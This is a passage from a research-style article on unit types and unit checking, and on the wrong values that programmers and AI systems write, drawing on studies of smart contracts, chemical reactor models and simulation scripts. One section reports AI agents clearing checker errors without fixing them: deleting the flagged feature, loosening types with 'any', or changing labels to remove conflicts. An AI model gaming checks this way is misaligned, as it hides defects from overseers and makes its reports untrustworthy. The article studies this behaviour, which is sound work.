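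It found inconsistencies in 211 of 3,484 code repositories, or 6%. In three quarters of the inconsistencies, a program assigned values in more than one unit to the same variable. The smaller 2017 survey that Allen cites found a share of 11%. So unit mistakes get into published code, though the tools detected none in most projects.

Neither survey measured what share of wrong values a unit checker would catch. To calculate that, the researchers would have needed a list of all the wrong values in the code, including those with consistent units. The tools also have no unit information for a number that is never used with a standard message, such as a distance typed directly into the program. And an inconsistency may be harmless, because a programmer may put a number in a field meant for another unit and read it back correctly later. The 6% could therefore underestimate or overestimate the share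 of projects that contain a harmful unit error.

### What ordinary types catch

For comparison, ordinary type checkers catch about 15% of bugs of all kinds in JavaScript, which doesn't check types before a program runs. *To Type or Not to Type* (Gao, Bird and Barr, 2017) reports this estimate from tests of two tools that add such a check, Facebook's Flow and Microsoft's TypeScript.

The researchers took a random sample of 400 bugs developers had fixed in public projects. For each one, they restored the code from just before the fix, added type labels by hand around the lines the fix had changed, and ran both checkers. They allowed themselves ten minutes per bug. In one of their examples, a function meant to add two numbers receives the number 3 and the text "0". JavaScript turns the 3 into text, joins the two and prints "30". Once the function's inputs are labelled "number", either checker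 reports the mistake.

The researchers accepted a label only if it would also fit the corrected program. Without that condition, they could have given some variable an absurd type and counted any bug as detected. The same condition matters in studies of unit types, because a false label can produce an error message on any line.

ScType's 51% is a share of accounting bugs, while this 15% is a share of all bugs, so the two can't be compared directly. If ScType caught 51% of the 72 accounting bugs in the contests, it would catch about 37 of the 341 exploitable bugs, or 11%. So even in programs that mainly move money, types for units and financial meanings would catch a slightly smaller share of exploitable bugs than ordinary types catch of everyday bugs. Most software does less arithmetic on money or physical quantities, so the share there is probably lower.

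The two kinds of checking would overlap very little, though, because Flow and TypeScript don't track units. Any wrong units that a unit checker catches would add to the 15%.

### Who found the bugs, and who wrote the rules?

All the smart contract figures describe bugs that somebody noticed, and many bugs probably went unnoticed. Of the accounting bugs in the contests, 59% had a single finder and 21% had two. Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many species a survey has missed. A standard formula squares the share seen once and divides by twice the share seen twice:

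```
0.59² / (2 × 0.21) = 0.83
```

On that estimate, about eight accounting bugs went unreported for every ten reported. The estimate is crude because it combines contests with very different numbers of entrants. The unreported bugs may also differ in kind from the reported ones. If people easily spot mismatched tokens and decimals, those bugs are overrepresented among the reports, and ScType would catch a smaller share of the unreported ones. It would catch a larger share if people overlook these mismatches because the code looks normal.

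A more awkward problem is that Zhang helped classify the bugs for the 2023 study, then designed the rules and tested them on bugs from the same data. Even if he didn't tailor any rule to a particular bug, what he learned from classifying them probably makes the tool perform better on these bugs than it would on new ones. The starting labels may be biased too, because the reports were public by the time of the test and whoever labelled the variables could have known which ones mattered.

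The best evidence against this worry is a trial on code whose bugs Zhang didn't know. He ran ScType on nine contracts from Tapioca DAO, a large project in a Code4rena contest, and found six new accounting bugs. Four of them could have led directly to a loss of funds, and he received $6,000 in rewards. This shows that the rules work on code they weren't based on, but the trial has no recall figure because it didn't count the accounting bugs that ScType missed.

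Trail of Bits, a security company with a large auditing business, had less reason to favour any one set of rules. In *246 Findings From our Smart Contract Audits* (2019), the company reviewed the problems its staff had found for clients and judged that almost half were unlikely to be found by automated tools, however much the tools improved. The review covers problems of every kind, so it doesn't confirm ScType's 51%, but it does make it less likely that a few more rules would catch Zhang's 24 out-of-scope bugs.

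Studies of bugs from public repositories and audits make types look less useful than they are, because they include only bugs that the programmer didn't notice first. Often those bugs have also survived tests and a colleague's review. Gao and colleagues point out that their 15% therefore understates how much a checker helps someone who is still writing the code. A programmer who mixes up metres and feet may get an error a second later and correct it, so the mistake is never counted.

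The same effect makes it hard to judge types by the bugs that remain in projects that already use them. Tang (2026) found that in many mature TypeScript projects, problems with tools and configuration were more common than type or logic faults. Type errors may never have been common in these projects, or the checker may have already removed most of them. To find out which, someone would have to record programmers' mistakes before the first check runs.

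## What wrong values do AI systems write?

An AI system's mistakes are easier to record than a programmer's, because a researcher can save the system's first draft before any checker runs. Few researchers have counted the wrong values in such drafts. The most detailed count comes from chemical engineering, where well over half of one model's errors involved units. There is less evidence from ordinary software, but it suggests that a much smaller share of errors involve units.

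### Unit errors in models of chemical reactors

In *Text2Model*, Rupprecht, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had language models turn written descriptions of chemical reactors into Modelica, a language for simulating physical systems. They tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. They also tested a copy of Llama fine-tuned (trained further) on 790 reactor descriptions paired with correct code. The descriptions gave values in randomly chosen units, so the models often had to convert to SI units. Modelica has commands for some conversions, such as degrees Celsius to kelvins, but values in calories have to be converted by hand.

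The researchers checked the code for 26 reactors and counted every error in eight categories:

| Error | Llama | Fine-tuned Llama | GPT-4o | Would a unit checker flag it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong conversion of a given value | 112 | 41 | 50 | Rarely |
| Conflicting units in an equation | 14 | 0 | 63 | Yes, if the labels are true |
| Miscopied or fabricated value | 0 | 17 | 1 | No |
| Incorrect equation | 112 | 39 | 42 | Sometimes |
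| Undefined variable | 4 | 29 | 0 | No need; ordinary tools do |
| Equations that can't be solved | 6 | 14 | 2 | No need |
| Wrong syntax in a declaration | 89 | 0 | 27 | No need |
| Other syntax errors | 56 | 15 | 4 | No need |

GPT-4o made 113 unit errors, more than four per reactor. Modelica's ordinary tools would report the errors in the last four rows, which leaves 156 GPT-4o errors that could produce a working simulation with wrong results.

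A checker that records units could catch the 63 conflicts, or 40% of the 156. GPT-4o tended to write out its conversion factors but didn't apply them consistently, so an equation might mix calories with joules, which is a scale error.

Wrong conversions are scale errors too, but harder to catch. Suppose a description gives an energy of 12 kilocalories per mole, which is 50,208 joules per mole, and the model writes 12,000 with the label "joules per mole". The label fits every equation that uses the number, so the checker reports no error. If the model had written "12 kilocalories per mole", a library with automatic conversion would have converted it correctly. With such a library, unit types could have prevented up to 113 of GPT-4o's 156 errors, or 72%. The same calculation gives 6% to 53% for the original Llama and 0% to 42% for the fine-tuned one.

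Counting some of the incorrect equations might raise these figures. Leaving out a factor often makes the units inconsistent, but a correct equation for an insulated reactor passes a unit check even if the user asked for a reactor that exchanges heat. Rupprecht and colleagues don't say how many equations were wrong in each way.

The fabricated values are magnitude errors. In a separate test, when the researchers left necessary values out of a description, both versions of Llama made up numbers. GPT-4o made up one value and left another undefined, which is the safer mistake because the software then reports the undefined value.

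These shares are probably much higher than in everyday programming, because the test deliberately varied the units. The researchers also drew most values at random from 0.0001 to 100,000, so a number's size did not indicate whether it was wrong. On four other reactors, which differed from the training examples, GPT-4o made only six unit errors.

Modelica has unit types, such as `Concentration` and `Density`, and the simulation software Dymola checks them. GPT-4o and the original Llama mostly declared their variables as plain `Real` numbers, so Dymola would have had no units to check. The fine-tuned Llama consistently used the unit types and had no unit conflicts, but its training had also taught it to convert every value to SI units at the start, which avoids conflicts by itself. The researchers also counted errors in first drafts, before Dymola could have reported any, so the result isn't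 evidence that the types prevented conflicts.

### Newer models and simulation scripts

More recent models still make scale errors. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, collected 240 scripts that eight models wrote for LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms. The models ranged from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, both released in April 2026. The hardest task was to simulate a niobium projectile hitting a target at 2 km/s, and only one of the 80 scripts for it was fully correct.

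Several LAMMPS scripts gave the projectile's speed as 2000, apparently in metres per second. The line `units metal` at the top of the script sets the units for all the numbers below it, with speeds in ångströms per picosecond. The right number was 20, so the projectile was 100 times too fast. A unit type would help here only if the script could attach a unit to the number, but LAMMPS takes a bare number.

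Other scripts contained magnitude errors. Some used a placeholder of 1 ångström for the spacing of atoms in a crystal, when the correct figure for niobium is about 3.3. *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) gives the example of a simulation that used a time step of 3 femtoseconds but needed 1. The simulation finishes and produces plausible data, but its thermodynamics are wrong. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) points out that a beginner might not notice, because recognizing wrong physics takes the expertise that beginners hope the AI will supply.

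Holbrook and colleagues also gave two Claude models a tool that checks a script's syntax and runs its first ten steps. Five of the six resulting scripts were correct. The sixth multiplied the simulated box's dimensions by the atomic spacing one time too many, which made the box 3.3 times too large in each direction. The tool didn't catch the error because the script ran normally. A unit type that treated the atomic spacing as a unit could have caught it.

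The LAMMPS study doesn't count unit errors separately, so it can't show whether they are becoming rarer. Results in *AI Buckingham* (2026) suggest they may be. The paper describes a system that looks for physical scaling laws, in which a language model states the dimensions of each variable and may revise them after a check. Revision raised the success rate by 52.5 percentage points for GPT-4o mini, 15 for GPT-4.1 mini and only 2 for GPT-5 mini, which got most of the dimensions right the first time. Stating a variable's dimensions is easier than using them correctly throughout a program, but GPT-4o's count of 113 is probably too high for a current model.

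### Errors that developers blame on AI

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence for ordinary software in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, which classifies 87 types of problem. They searched the messages on public code changes from January 2022 to October 2025 for phrases such as "fixed bug introduced by Copilot". Of 914 matches, 230 were accessible, distinct and clearly about a fault in AI-written code. They also read 299 conversations in which ChatGPT apologized or conceded a point, and found 453 exchanges about a visible mistake. In addition, they interviewed 20 people who use AI to write code.

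None of the 87 error types is a wrong unit. The closest are wrong parameters (32 instances), hard-coded invalid values (15) and arithmetic errors (8), which together make up about 7% of the roughly 800 instances. Some of these 55 may be unit errors, but none of the published examples is.

In one example, Copilot updated a program to a new version of a software library and made up the checksum, a code for verifying the download. A checksum has no unit, so unit types don't apply. In another, ChatGPT wrote `keyboard.is_pressed(20)` to detect the Caps Lock key, but the program reacted to the letter T. The number 20 means Caps Lock in Windows' list of key codes, but T in the list of codes that keyboards send. Both codes are pure numbers, so this is a kind error, and a semantic type for each list could have caught it.

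The classification includes 49 configuration problems, such as missing libraries, incompatible versions and faulty settings for automated tests. It has no type for a wrong timeout, memory limit or price. AI systems may rarely get these values wrong, but this method would miss most such mistakes anyway, because a case enters the data only if somebody notices the error and blames the AI in writing. Nineteen of the 20 interviewees said that AI tools produce subtle errors that are hard to find by reading the code. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of about 200 developers, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code written by AI agents.

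*AI code causes real world production outages* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports a survey in which 81% of 300 engineering leaders had seen an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months. The survey came from Undo, which sells debugging software, and the published figures don't separate wrong values from other faults.

Scale errors are the only kind with a substantial count, which comes from a test designed to provoke them. Hardly any dimension errors have been counted. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (2025) mentions "failures in currency understanding" in AI-written smart contracts, which could include mix-ups like Moonwell's, but gives no number.

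### How models respond to type errors

Catching a wrong unit helps only if the AI system then fixes the value. Research on ordinary types shows that models are good at getting code to compile, but the effect on correctness is less consistent.

*Compiler-Guided Inference-Time Adaptation* (Li and Krishnamachari, 2026) tested GPT-5 on 56 exercises in Idris, a rarely used language with strict types. GPT-5 solved 22 at the first attempt and 54 after up to 20 rounds of feedback from compiler errors and failed tests. It solved 27 with up to five rounds of feedback from failed tests alone. Much of the gain came from correcting syntax and missing functions in an unfamiliar language, so it is weak evidence that the types exposed wrong values.

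Another approach enforces types while the model writes. The system in Mündler, He and colleagues (2025), *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, checks each token, the small piece of code a model produces at each step, and rejects any that can't lead to a program with consistent types. In TypeScript tests, this cut compilation errors by more than half when models wrote new programs or translated existing ones. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a model that got 60% right would reach about 62% or 63%.

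In one of their examples, a function needs text, but the program has a number called `num`. The system allows both `num.toString()`, which turns 12 into "12", and `num.isFinite().toString()`, which produces "true". Both results have the right type, but only the first represents the number. Unit types leave a similar gap because a wrong conversion factor can have the same type as the right one.

Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Compilation*, instead explain each error to the model before it has finished the program. Their tool fills the gaps in the partial program with placeholders so that the ordinary Rust compiler can check it. In tests of seven models, most combinations of model and task had fewer compilation errors and more correct programs than with feedback at the end. *From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), however, found that models given a compiler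 fixed the errors it reported but no others. A larger share of their programs compiled, but the programs' meaning was no closer to the reference solutions.

That narrow kind of repair might work better for unit errors. A unit error often means that the program's formula or a number in it is wrong, whereas a missing bracket has little to do with whether the formula is right. Fixing a unit error properly should therefore improve the result more than fixing a typical compilation error.

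The wording of the error message matters too. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), models playing a text-based game recovered much better when the message included the rejected command and the commands allowed at that point. The location alone wasn't enough. A unit checker can easily give similar detail by naming the expected unit and the one it found, but that also makes it easy to clear the error with a false label, as with Moonwell's feed.

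Feedback based on a wrong expectation can make code worse. In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a checker that compares the equations in a simulation with the intended ones. It flagged 1,286 of 1,313 deliberate changes to the physics and accepted all 962 harmless rewrites. But when the intended equations came from a model's own misreading of the request, the checker's reports could introduce that misreading into the code. They were then less useful than asking the model to check its own work. Correcting the misreadings made the reports more useful than a self-check. A false unit label could similarly lead a model to replace a correct formula with a wrong one.

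### Clearing the error without fixing the value

AI agents sometimes satisfy a checker by removing whatever it flags. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 proposed code changes and asked three Claude models to repair them. Reports that gave the location and goal of each repair raised the largest model's success rate from 45% to 93%. These reports also included a warning if the agent deleted a file that the change had added. The largest model removed the new feature in 17 of 125 runs without the warning and in none with it. Wynter's company sells the checker, but the scoring didn't rely on it.

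With types, the equivalent is to replace a precise type with a looser one. TypeScript's `any` type accepts every value and largely turns off type checking. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests by AI agents with 269 by people, all of which involved type changes. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, nine times the average of 0.24 for people.

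The comparison is rough because the agents may have had different tasks or made larger changes, and the study doesn't adjust for either. The agents also varied, and GitHub Copilot removed `any` more often than it added it. Still, maintainers accepted 45.8% of the agents' requests and 25.3% of the people's, so the looser types evidently didn't deter many maintainers.

Nobody seems to have counted how often agents strip or falsify unit labels. Teams could at least make such changes visible. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes agents that add types to old code. If they can't fix an error without changing what the program does, they add a comment that suppresses it. They also mark suspected bugs for a person to review.

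### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have compared AI-written code with and without unit types. The nearest comparison is in *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026), which covers ordinary types at one company. While the company used Claude Opus, fixes made up 20 of 48 code changes in TypeScript (42%) and 46 of 95 in Python (48%), which has no type check before the program runs. A gap that small could easily be due to chance. After the company switched to GLM, a locally run model, fixes made up 63% of changes in TypeScript and 87% in Python. The larger gap fits the idea that types help a weaker model more, but the company may have used the two languages for different kinds of work.

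A proper experiment would give the same tasks to the same models in three versions:

| Version | How the model writes numbers | What the model gets back |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Ordinary numbers | Compiler errors and test failures |
| Named | Ordinary numbers, with the unit in each name | The same |
| Typed | Numbers with unit types | The same, plus unit errors |

All three versions would need the same limit on revisions, since extra attempts alone can improve code. Comparing "plain" with "named" would show whether making the model state each unit helps, and comparing "named" with "typed" would show what the checking adds.

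The tasks should come from real projects, so that unit errors are about as common as in normal work. Some should involve only calculations inside a program, while others should read numbers from a file or price feed whose documentation gives the unit. The researchers would run every program on inputs with known answers and use those answers, rather than the unit checker, to decide which values are wrong. A tool could then strip out the unit types, so that reviewers sorting the wrong values into the four classes wouldn't know which version they were reading. The researchers would separately count false labels and loosened types to measure how often a model had silenced the checker.

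The number of tasks needed depends on how common unit errors are. If they affect 10% of plain programs and types halve that, the researchers would need about 430 tasks per version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they affect only 2%, the number rises to about 2,300. Running the same task many times is a poor substitute for adding different tasks, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes.

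An easier first step would be to repeat the reactor test with a current AI model, once with plain `Real` numbers and once with Modelica's unit types, each time returning Dymola's messages to the model so it can revise its code. Rupprecht and colleagues already suggest returning failed simulations to the model. If the unit types removed the conflicts between equations but not the wrong conversions, the next test would be to let the model enter each value in its original unit.

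## Who supplies the unit labels, and how often are they right?

A unit checker compares labels, so someone has to label the variables correctly first. In a controlled experiment, programmers who worked out a variable's unit from the code were right about half the time. AI systems label faster and often more accurately, but one that labels its own code can repeat a misunderstanding it had when writing it.

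### Programmers choosing units

In *Assessing the Type Annotation Burden*, Ore, Elbaum and colleagues (2018) showed 71 programmers short C++ snippets from public robotics projects. Each snippet had one highlighted variable, and the programmer picked its unit from a list of 21 options, including "no units" and "other". Without help, they got 71 of 138 answers right (51%).

Correct answers took 136 seconds on average, and all answers, right or wrong, averaged 152 seconds. At that pace, labeling a program with 100 variables would take more than four hours, and about half of the labels would be wrong.

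A project's own developers would probably label units more accurately than the study's programmers, who hadn't written the code and saw at most one function of it. The researchers recruited these programmers through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and three quarters had less than a year's experience with robots or similar systems. But those with more than five years of programming experience were right only 56% of the time, against 50% for the rest, a gap that could easily be chance. A team that takes over AI-written code is in much the same position as these programmers, because nobody on the team wrote it.

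The participants also explained their answers. Half of the unaided answers relied on the variable's name alone. Of those, 36 were right and 35 were wrong. People who also worked through the arithmetic were right in 20 of 25 cases. Comments helped too, but only two of the 20 pieces of code had comments with a clue to the unit.

Variable names can mislead. The name `gyro_z` suggests a gyroscope, which measures rotation, but the researchers' answer key gives the variable's unit as metres per second squared, a unit of acceleration. Two of six people chose that unit without help. Either the name is wrong or the program puts a rotation rate where an acceleration belongs. If the program is wrong, the answer key gives the unit the program needs, not the unit the number has, which is the same problem as with Moonwell's price feed.

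For some questions, the researchers added a suggested unit with a warning that it might not be correct. This table gives the share of right answers:

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 89% | 82% | 36% |
| Medium | 51% | 77% | 28% |
| Hard | 17% | 50% | 23% |
| All | 51% | 73% | 28% |

The researchers sorted the questions by how many people got them right without help. Each question had only about six to eleven unaided answers, so the small drop from 89% to 82% is probably chance, but the drop from 89% to 36% is not. Many people who could have found the unit themselves evidently trusted a bad suggestion instead. Of the 98 wrong answers that followed a wrong suggestion, 30 copied it, and these account for nearly all of the extra errors.

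A correct suggestion raised accuracy by 22 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 23. Ore and colleagues therefore advise that tools suggest a unit only when confidence in it is above 50%. The same group's tool Phriky, which takes units from standard robot messages, suggested a unit for only seven of the 20 variables. Five of the seven were correct, which is above the 50% threshold.

### A language model as the labeller

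ScType, the type checker for accounting bugs, needed a person to supply its starting labels. In a system called ABAuditor, Zhang and Zhang used GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, to supply them instead. The model labels only global variables and the inputs of functions that a user can call, which are where numbers enter the program. Each label is one of six financial meanings: raw balance, net rate, interest rate, debt, price and reserve. A net rate is the share left after a fee, so a 10% fee gives a net rate of 0.9.

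From there, 119 fixed rules work out the meaning of every other number and report forbidden combinations. One rule forbids dividing one reserve by another, because a price calculated that way can be manipulated. This rule caught a real bug in code from the crypto project Abracadabra. Only two of the hundreds of people in an audit contest had found it.

Zhang and Zhang explain the system with an exchange that charges its fee twice. In simplified form, the code is:

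```
net_amount   = amount * net_rate        // deducts the fee
final_amount = net_amount * net_rate    // deducts it again
payout       = final_amount * price
```

With a 10% fee, a user who pays in 100 tokens should have 90 left to exchange, but this code leaves 81. Suppose the model labels `net_rate` and `price` correctly but labels `amount`, which is the user's money, as a reserve belonging to the contract. The rules forbid multiplying a reserve by a net rate, because that would mean the contract was charging itself a fee. ABAuditor therefore reports an error in the first line, which is correct.

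Before reporting a bug, ABAuditor sends the model a trace, which lists every step from the original labels to the broken rule, and prompts it to check whether any label could be wrong. The model relabels `amount` as a raw balance. When ABAuditor runs the rules again, the first line passes and produces a "net balance", money from which the contract has already taken a fee. The second line multiplies a net balance by a net rate, which the rules forbid. This time the model identifies no wrong labels, so ABAuditor reports the bug.

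Zhang and Zhang compared the model's labels with 82 that people had supplied. They also ran the system on 23 projects with 40 known accounting bugs; 21 of those bugs were within the scope of the rules.

| Who supplied the labels | Labels that match the researchers' | Bugs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers | 82 of 82 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples in the prompt | 32 | 17 | 31 |
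| GPT-3.5, with examples | 62 | 19 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini, fine-tuned, with examples | 71 | 19 | 9 |
| GPT-3.5, with examples, variable names removed | 26 | 14 | 21 |

The 62 matching labels, or 76%, are a modest result, because 55 of the 82 numbers were raw balances and a program that labelled every number "raw balance" would have scored 67%. The fine-tuned GPT-4o mini clearly beat that with 87%, and current models would probably do better. GPT-3.5 took about two minutes and cost about five cents per project.

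GPT-3.5's 20 wrong labels didn't cause it to miss any bugs, partly by luck, because most of them were on variables that weren't involved in a bug. When the researchers replaced the variable names with `v1`, `v2` and so on, the model's accuracy fell to 32% and it missed five bugs it had caught before. Like the programmers in the robotics experiment, it had relied heavily on names, so a misleading name will often lead both a model and the person who checks its work to the wrong label.

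The trace cut false alarms from 22 to 10 without losing any detected bugs, but ABAuditor uses it only after a warning. Most of the remaining wrong labels had caused no warning, so the model never rechecked them. More rounds of feedback wouldn't find a wrong label that hides a bug, because it causes no warning either.

A fixed list of meanings also causes errors. On eight newer projects, ABAuditor found six bugs, two of them previously unknown. It missed another because its list had no label for a reward rate.

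### Labels in comments

Trail of Bits has built a labelling tool that makes up a new list of units for each program. It borrows its notation from Reserve Protocol, a crypto project whose developers write a unit in a comment beside each variable. Trail of Bits' *Spotting issues in DeFi with dimensional analysis* reproduces this one:

```
/// @param prices D27{UoA/tok} Prices for each token
```

`UoA` is the unit of account, probably the dollar, and `tok` is a whole token. `D27` means the program has multiplied the number by 10²⁷, so it stores $2 per token as 2 × 10²⁷. Reserve's style guide, *solidity style*, also labels the smallest amount of a token `qTok`. The guide compares labelling units to type checking, but the compiler ignores comments, so a developer has to do the checking.

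Trail of Bits uses a bug from the crypto project CAP Labs to show what such labels can catch. CAP's users hold shares in a vault, a contract that invests their tokens, and each share is worth more tokens as the vault earns money. This code, slightly simplified, should calculate the price of a share:

```
decimals          = capToken.decimals()               // 18
pricePerFullShare = vault.convertToAssets(decimals)
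answer            = tokenPrice * pricePerFullShare / decimals
```

The function `convertToAssets` takes an amount of shares in their smallest units, and one full share is 10¹⁸ units. The code passes it 18, the number of decimal places, instead of 10¹⁸. Suppose a token costs $1 and a share is worth 1.05 tokens. Correct code converts 10¹⁸ units into 1.05 × 10¹⁸, divides by 10¹⁸ and gets $1.05. The faulty code converts 18 units into 18.9. The contract rounds that down to 18, and dividing by 18 gives $1.00. The price stays at $1.00 until a share is worth about 1.056 tokens, then jumps to about $1.056.

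An error of about 5% looks plausible, and an ordinary type checker accepts the code because both numbers are `uint256`. With unit labels, `decimals` is a pure number and the function expects an amount of shares, so the two conflict. Trail of Bits' *CAP Labs Covered Agent Protocol* (2025) rates the bug as high severity. It is the only one of the review's 29 findings whose title points to a wrong unit or scale.

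### The Trail of Bits plugin

In March 2026 the company released a plugin that writes and compares such labels, for use in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Trail of Bits' *Try our new dimensional analysis Claude plugin* describes four phases:

1. An AI agent reads the program and lists its basic units, such as each token, the share and the second, along with common combinations. It saves the list in a file for the other agents.
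2. Several agents divide up the code and write labels in comments beside stored variables, function inputs and complicated formulas.
3. Agents carry the labels from each function to the functions that call it, and fill in files that have none. They also try to repair labels that turn out to be too vague or badly guessed.
4. Agents look for conflicts in assignments, arithmetic and calls between functions, and rank the conflicts by severity.

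Trail of Bits tested the plugin on dimensional bugs that its auditors had found in several projects, running it ten times on each. Recall was 93% with the plugin (standard deviation 12 percentage points) and 50% with a plain prompt (standard deviation 20 points). If the result holds on other projects, the plugin is a large improvement on asking a model to look for bugs.

The audits are unpublished, so nobody outside the company can repeat the test. The company doesn't give the number of bugs or the precision, which matters because a tool that flagged every line would have a recall of 100%. The 93% is a share of dimensional bugs only, so it can't be compared with ScType's 51% of all accounting bugs.

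The plugin may also have had an advantage in the test. Its current instructions, Trail of Bits' *Dimensional Analysis*, list warning signs, and the first is a decimals count used in place of an amount, which was the CAP Labs mistake. If the company had some of the test's bugs in mind when it wrote a list like this, the plugin would probably do less well on unfamiliar ones.

The plugin can make mistakes in comparing labels as well as in writing them, because an AI agent with a written prompt does the comparison, which Trail of Bits describes as mechanical. The company accepts that some errors will always get through, and in the earlier post it calls for a conventional analysis tool that would track units across a whole program.

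The third phase carries the same risk as ABAuditor's trace. An agent that changes a label to remove a conflict may be correcting a bad guess or removing the only evidence of a bug. The agents have instructions to work without waiting for human approval, to make a best guess when unsure of a unit, and to mention the uncertainty in the final report. They also have instructions to use the project's existing list of units, if there is one. A team that writes this list itself, from documentation, can therefore correct the agents' vocabulary before they label anything.

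### Looking the dimensions up

Physics has an advantage over finance here, because reference works list the dimensions of most quantities. *AI Buckingham*, the November 2026 paper on scaling laws, tests how much a lookup helps. Three models read descriptions of ten physical problems and stated the dimensions of every quantity. Each problem had two versions, and the second replaced one quantity's name with an explanation of it, so that the model couldn't rely on recognizing the name. Each model read each version ten times, for 600 trials in total.

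A separate checker then searched a collection of 247 physical quantities and compared the entries with the model's answer. The search used the quantity's name and context but not the model's proposed dimensions, so a wrong proposal couldn't steer the search towards a matching entry. If the checker found a conflict, the model could revise its answer once.

A trial succeeded only if all the dimensions were right and the answer passed the check. After revision, GPT-4o mini succeeded in 89% of trials, GPT-4.1 mini in 97% and GPT-5 mini in 98.5%. Revision brought GPT-4o mini, the weakest model, close to the others by raising its success rate substantially.

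GPT-5 mini was the checker in every trial, so the weaker models had a stronger one to correct them. When GPT-5 mini checked its own answers, any improvement had to come from the reference entries or from a second look. In one such case, it had taken the symbol η for magnetic diffusivity when the problem meant electrical resistivity, and the retrieved definitions led it to the right quantity. The study didn't test the checker without the reference entries, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from them.

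The checker also introduced errors. Of the 31 trials that failed in the end, six failed because the checker made faulty corrections or citations in a problem about rough surfaces, where every model had all the dimensions right at the first attempt.

### When one AI writes the value and its label

Labels still help catch slips when the code's author writes them. If a model knows that one energy is in calories and another in joules but forgets to convert, the checker will catch the mistake from the model's own labels. GPT-4o made 63 errors of roughly this kind in the reactor test. But if a model misunderstands what a number means, it will write the wrong number and a label that agrees with it, so the checker will find no conflict.

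The CAP Labs bug shows how a wrong label can defeat a checker. Suppose an AI system wrote the code believing that `decimals()` returns the size of one full share. It would label `decimals` as an amount of shares, which is what `convertToAssets` requires. The last line multiplies dollars per token by tokens and divides by shares, which gives dollars per share, the correct unit for the answer. Every line would therefore pass the check even though the price is wrong.

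Having a second model write the labels could catch some of these mistakes, but not all. In the real code, the variable's full name is `capTokenDecimals`, so a second model would probably recognize a decimals count. But an author who misunderstood the function might well have called the variable `oneShare`, and a labeller that relies on names would repeat the mistake. Two models that work from the same mistaken instructions will also agree with each other, even if different companies trained them.

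A second labeller also has to be very accurate. Suppose an AI system writes 1,000 numbers and misunderstands the units of 10. Suppose also that a second model labels the numbers with 87% accuracy, like the fine-tuned GPT-4o mini, and makes its mistakes independently. It would disagree with the first system about 9 of the 10 errors, but it would also mislabel about 130 of the 990 correct numbers, so only about one in 15 disagreements would be a real error. With 99% accuracy, about half of the disagreements would be real errors.

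Taking the label from documentation works better in the CAP example. The standard for crypto tokens defines `decimals()` as a number of decimal places, and ERC-4626, the standard for vaults, defines the input of `convertToAssets` as an amount of shares. With these labels, the second line of the code is an error regardless of what its author believed or what the variable is called. Thousands of contracts use the same functions, so somebody only has to write the labels once. Phriky's labels for standard robot messages work the same way.

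Somebody can still make a mistake when copying a label from the documentation. Trail of Bits writes that `convertToAssets` expects a number of assets, but the function takes shares and returns assets. A checker with that label would still catch the CAP bug, because a decimals count isn't an amount of assets either. But it would also reject the corrected code, which passes one full share. An error in a shared label affects every program that uses it, so somebody is likely to notice it soon.

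A trusted interface can supply a unit label only if it always uses the same unit, and Chainlink's price function doesn't. When the AI system chooses a number itself, such as a timeout of 30, no outside source supplies a label for it. The setting's documentation shows which unit the program expects, but only the person who asked for the timeout knows whether they wanted 30 seconds.

People can check the labels that no interface supplies, but showing them the AI's answer first may do harm. In an experiment by Ore and colleagues, programmers who saw a wrong suggestion found the right unit 28% of the time, against 51% for those who saw no suggestion. If the suggestions had come from a model that was right 87% of the time, programmers with the same accuracy as those in the experiment would have got about 67% of the labels right, so accepting every suggestion would have been better. This comparison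 is rough, because the 87% comes from financial meanings and the programmers were labelling physical units in unfamiliar code. A reviewer who wants to catch an AI's wrong labels should therefore choose a unit before looking at the AI's choice, with the provider's documentation open. At two minutes or more per label, few teams could do this for a whole program, but they could do it for the prices, fees and limits that enter from outside.

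## How many false alarms does unit checking raise?

In tests on robot and drone code, 13% to 38% of the main reports from four checkers were false alarms. The share may be over half if we also count mismatches that programmers wrote on purpose.

When a tool guesses the units of unlabelled variables, its false alarms are about code that already runs, so somebody has to read each one but can then ignore it. A strict type system such as F#'s uses declared units instead of guessing, but it won't compile code that mixes them, even when the programmer did so on purpose, and the programmer has to change the code before it will run. The measured false-alarm rates come from tools that guess, so they don't show how often a strict type system rejects code that mixes units on purpose.

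### Four tools that guess

Phriky-units is the tool behind the 2017 finding that 11% of 213 robotics systems had inconsistent units. Ore, Detweiler and Elbaum spent three or four days recording the units of 246 values in ROS's shared libraries (*Lightweight Detection of Physical Unit Inconsistencies without Program Annotations*, 2017), and the tool carries those units through any program that uses the libraries. Of its 46 high-confidence reports, 40 were right (87%). The six wrong reports came from programs that calculate a vector product themselves. Multiplying two lengths gives square metres, but these programs store the answer in a field meant for metres.

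Phriky-units also makes low-confidence reports, in which part of the calculation has no known unit. Only 64 of 171 such reports (37%) were right. A typical cause of false alarms is a plain constant such as 10,000, which may have a unit that the code never states.

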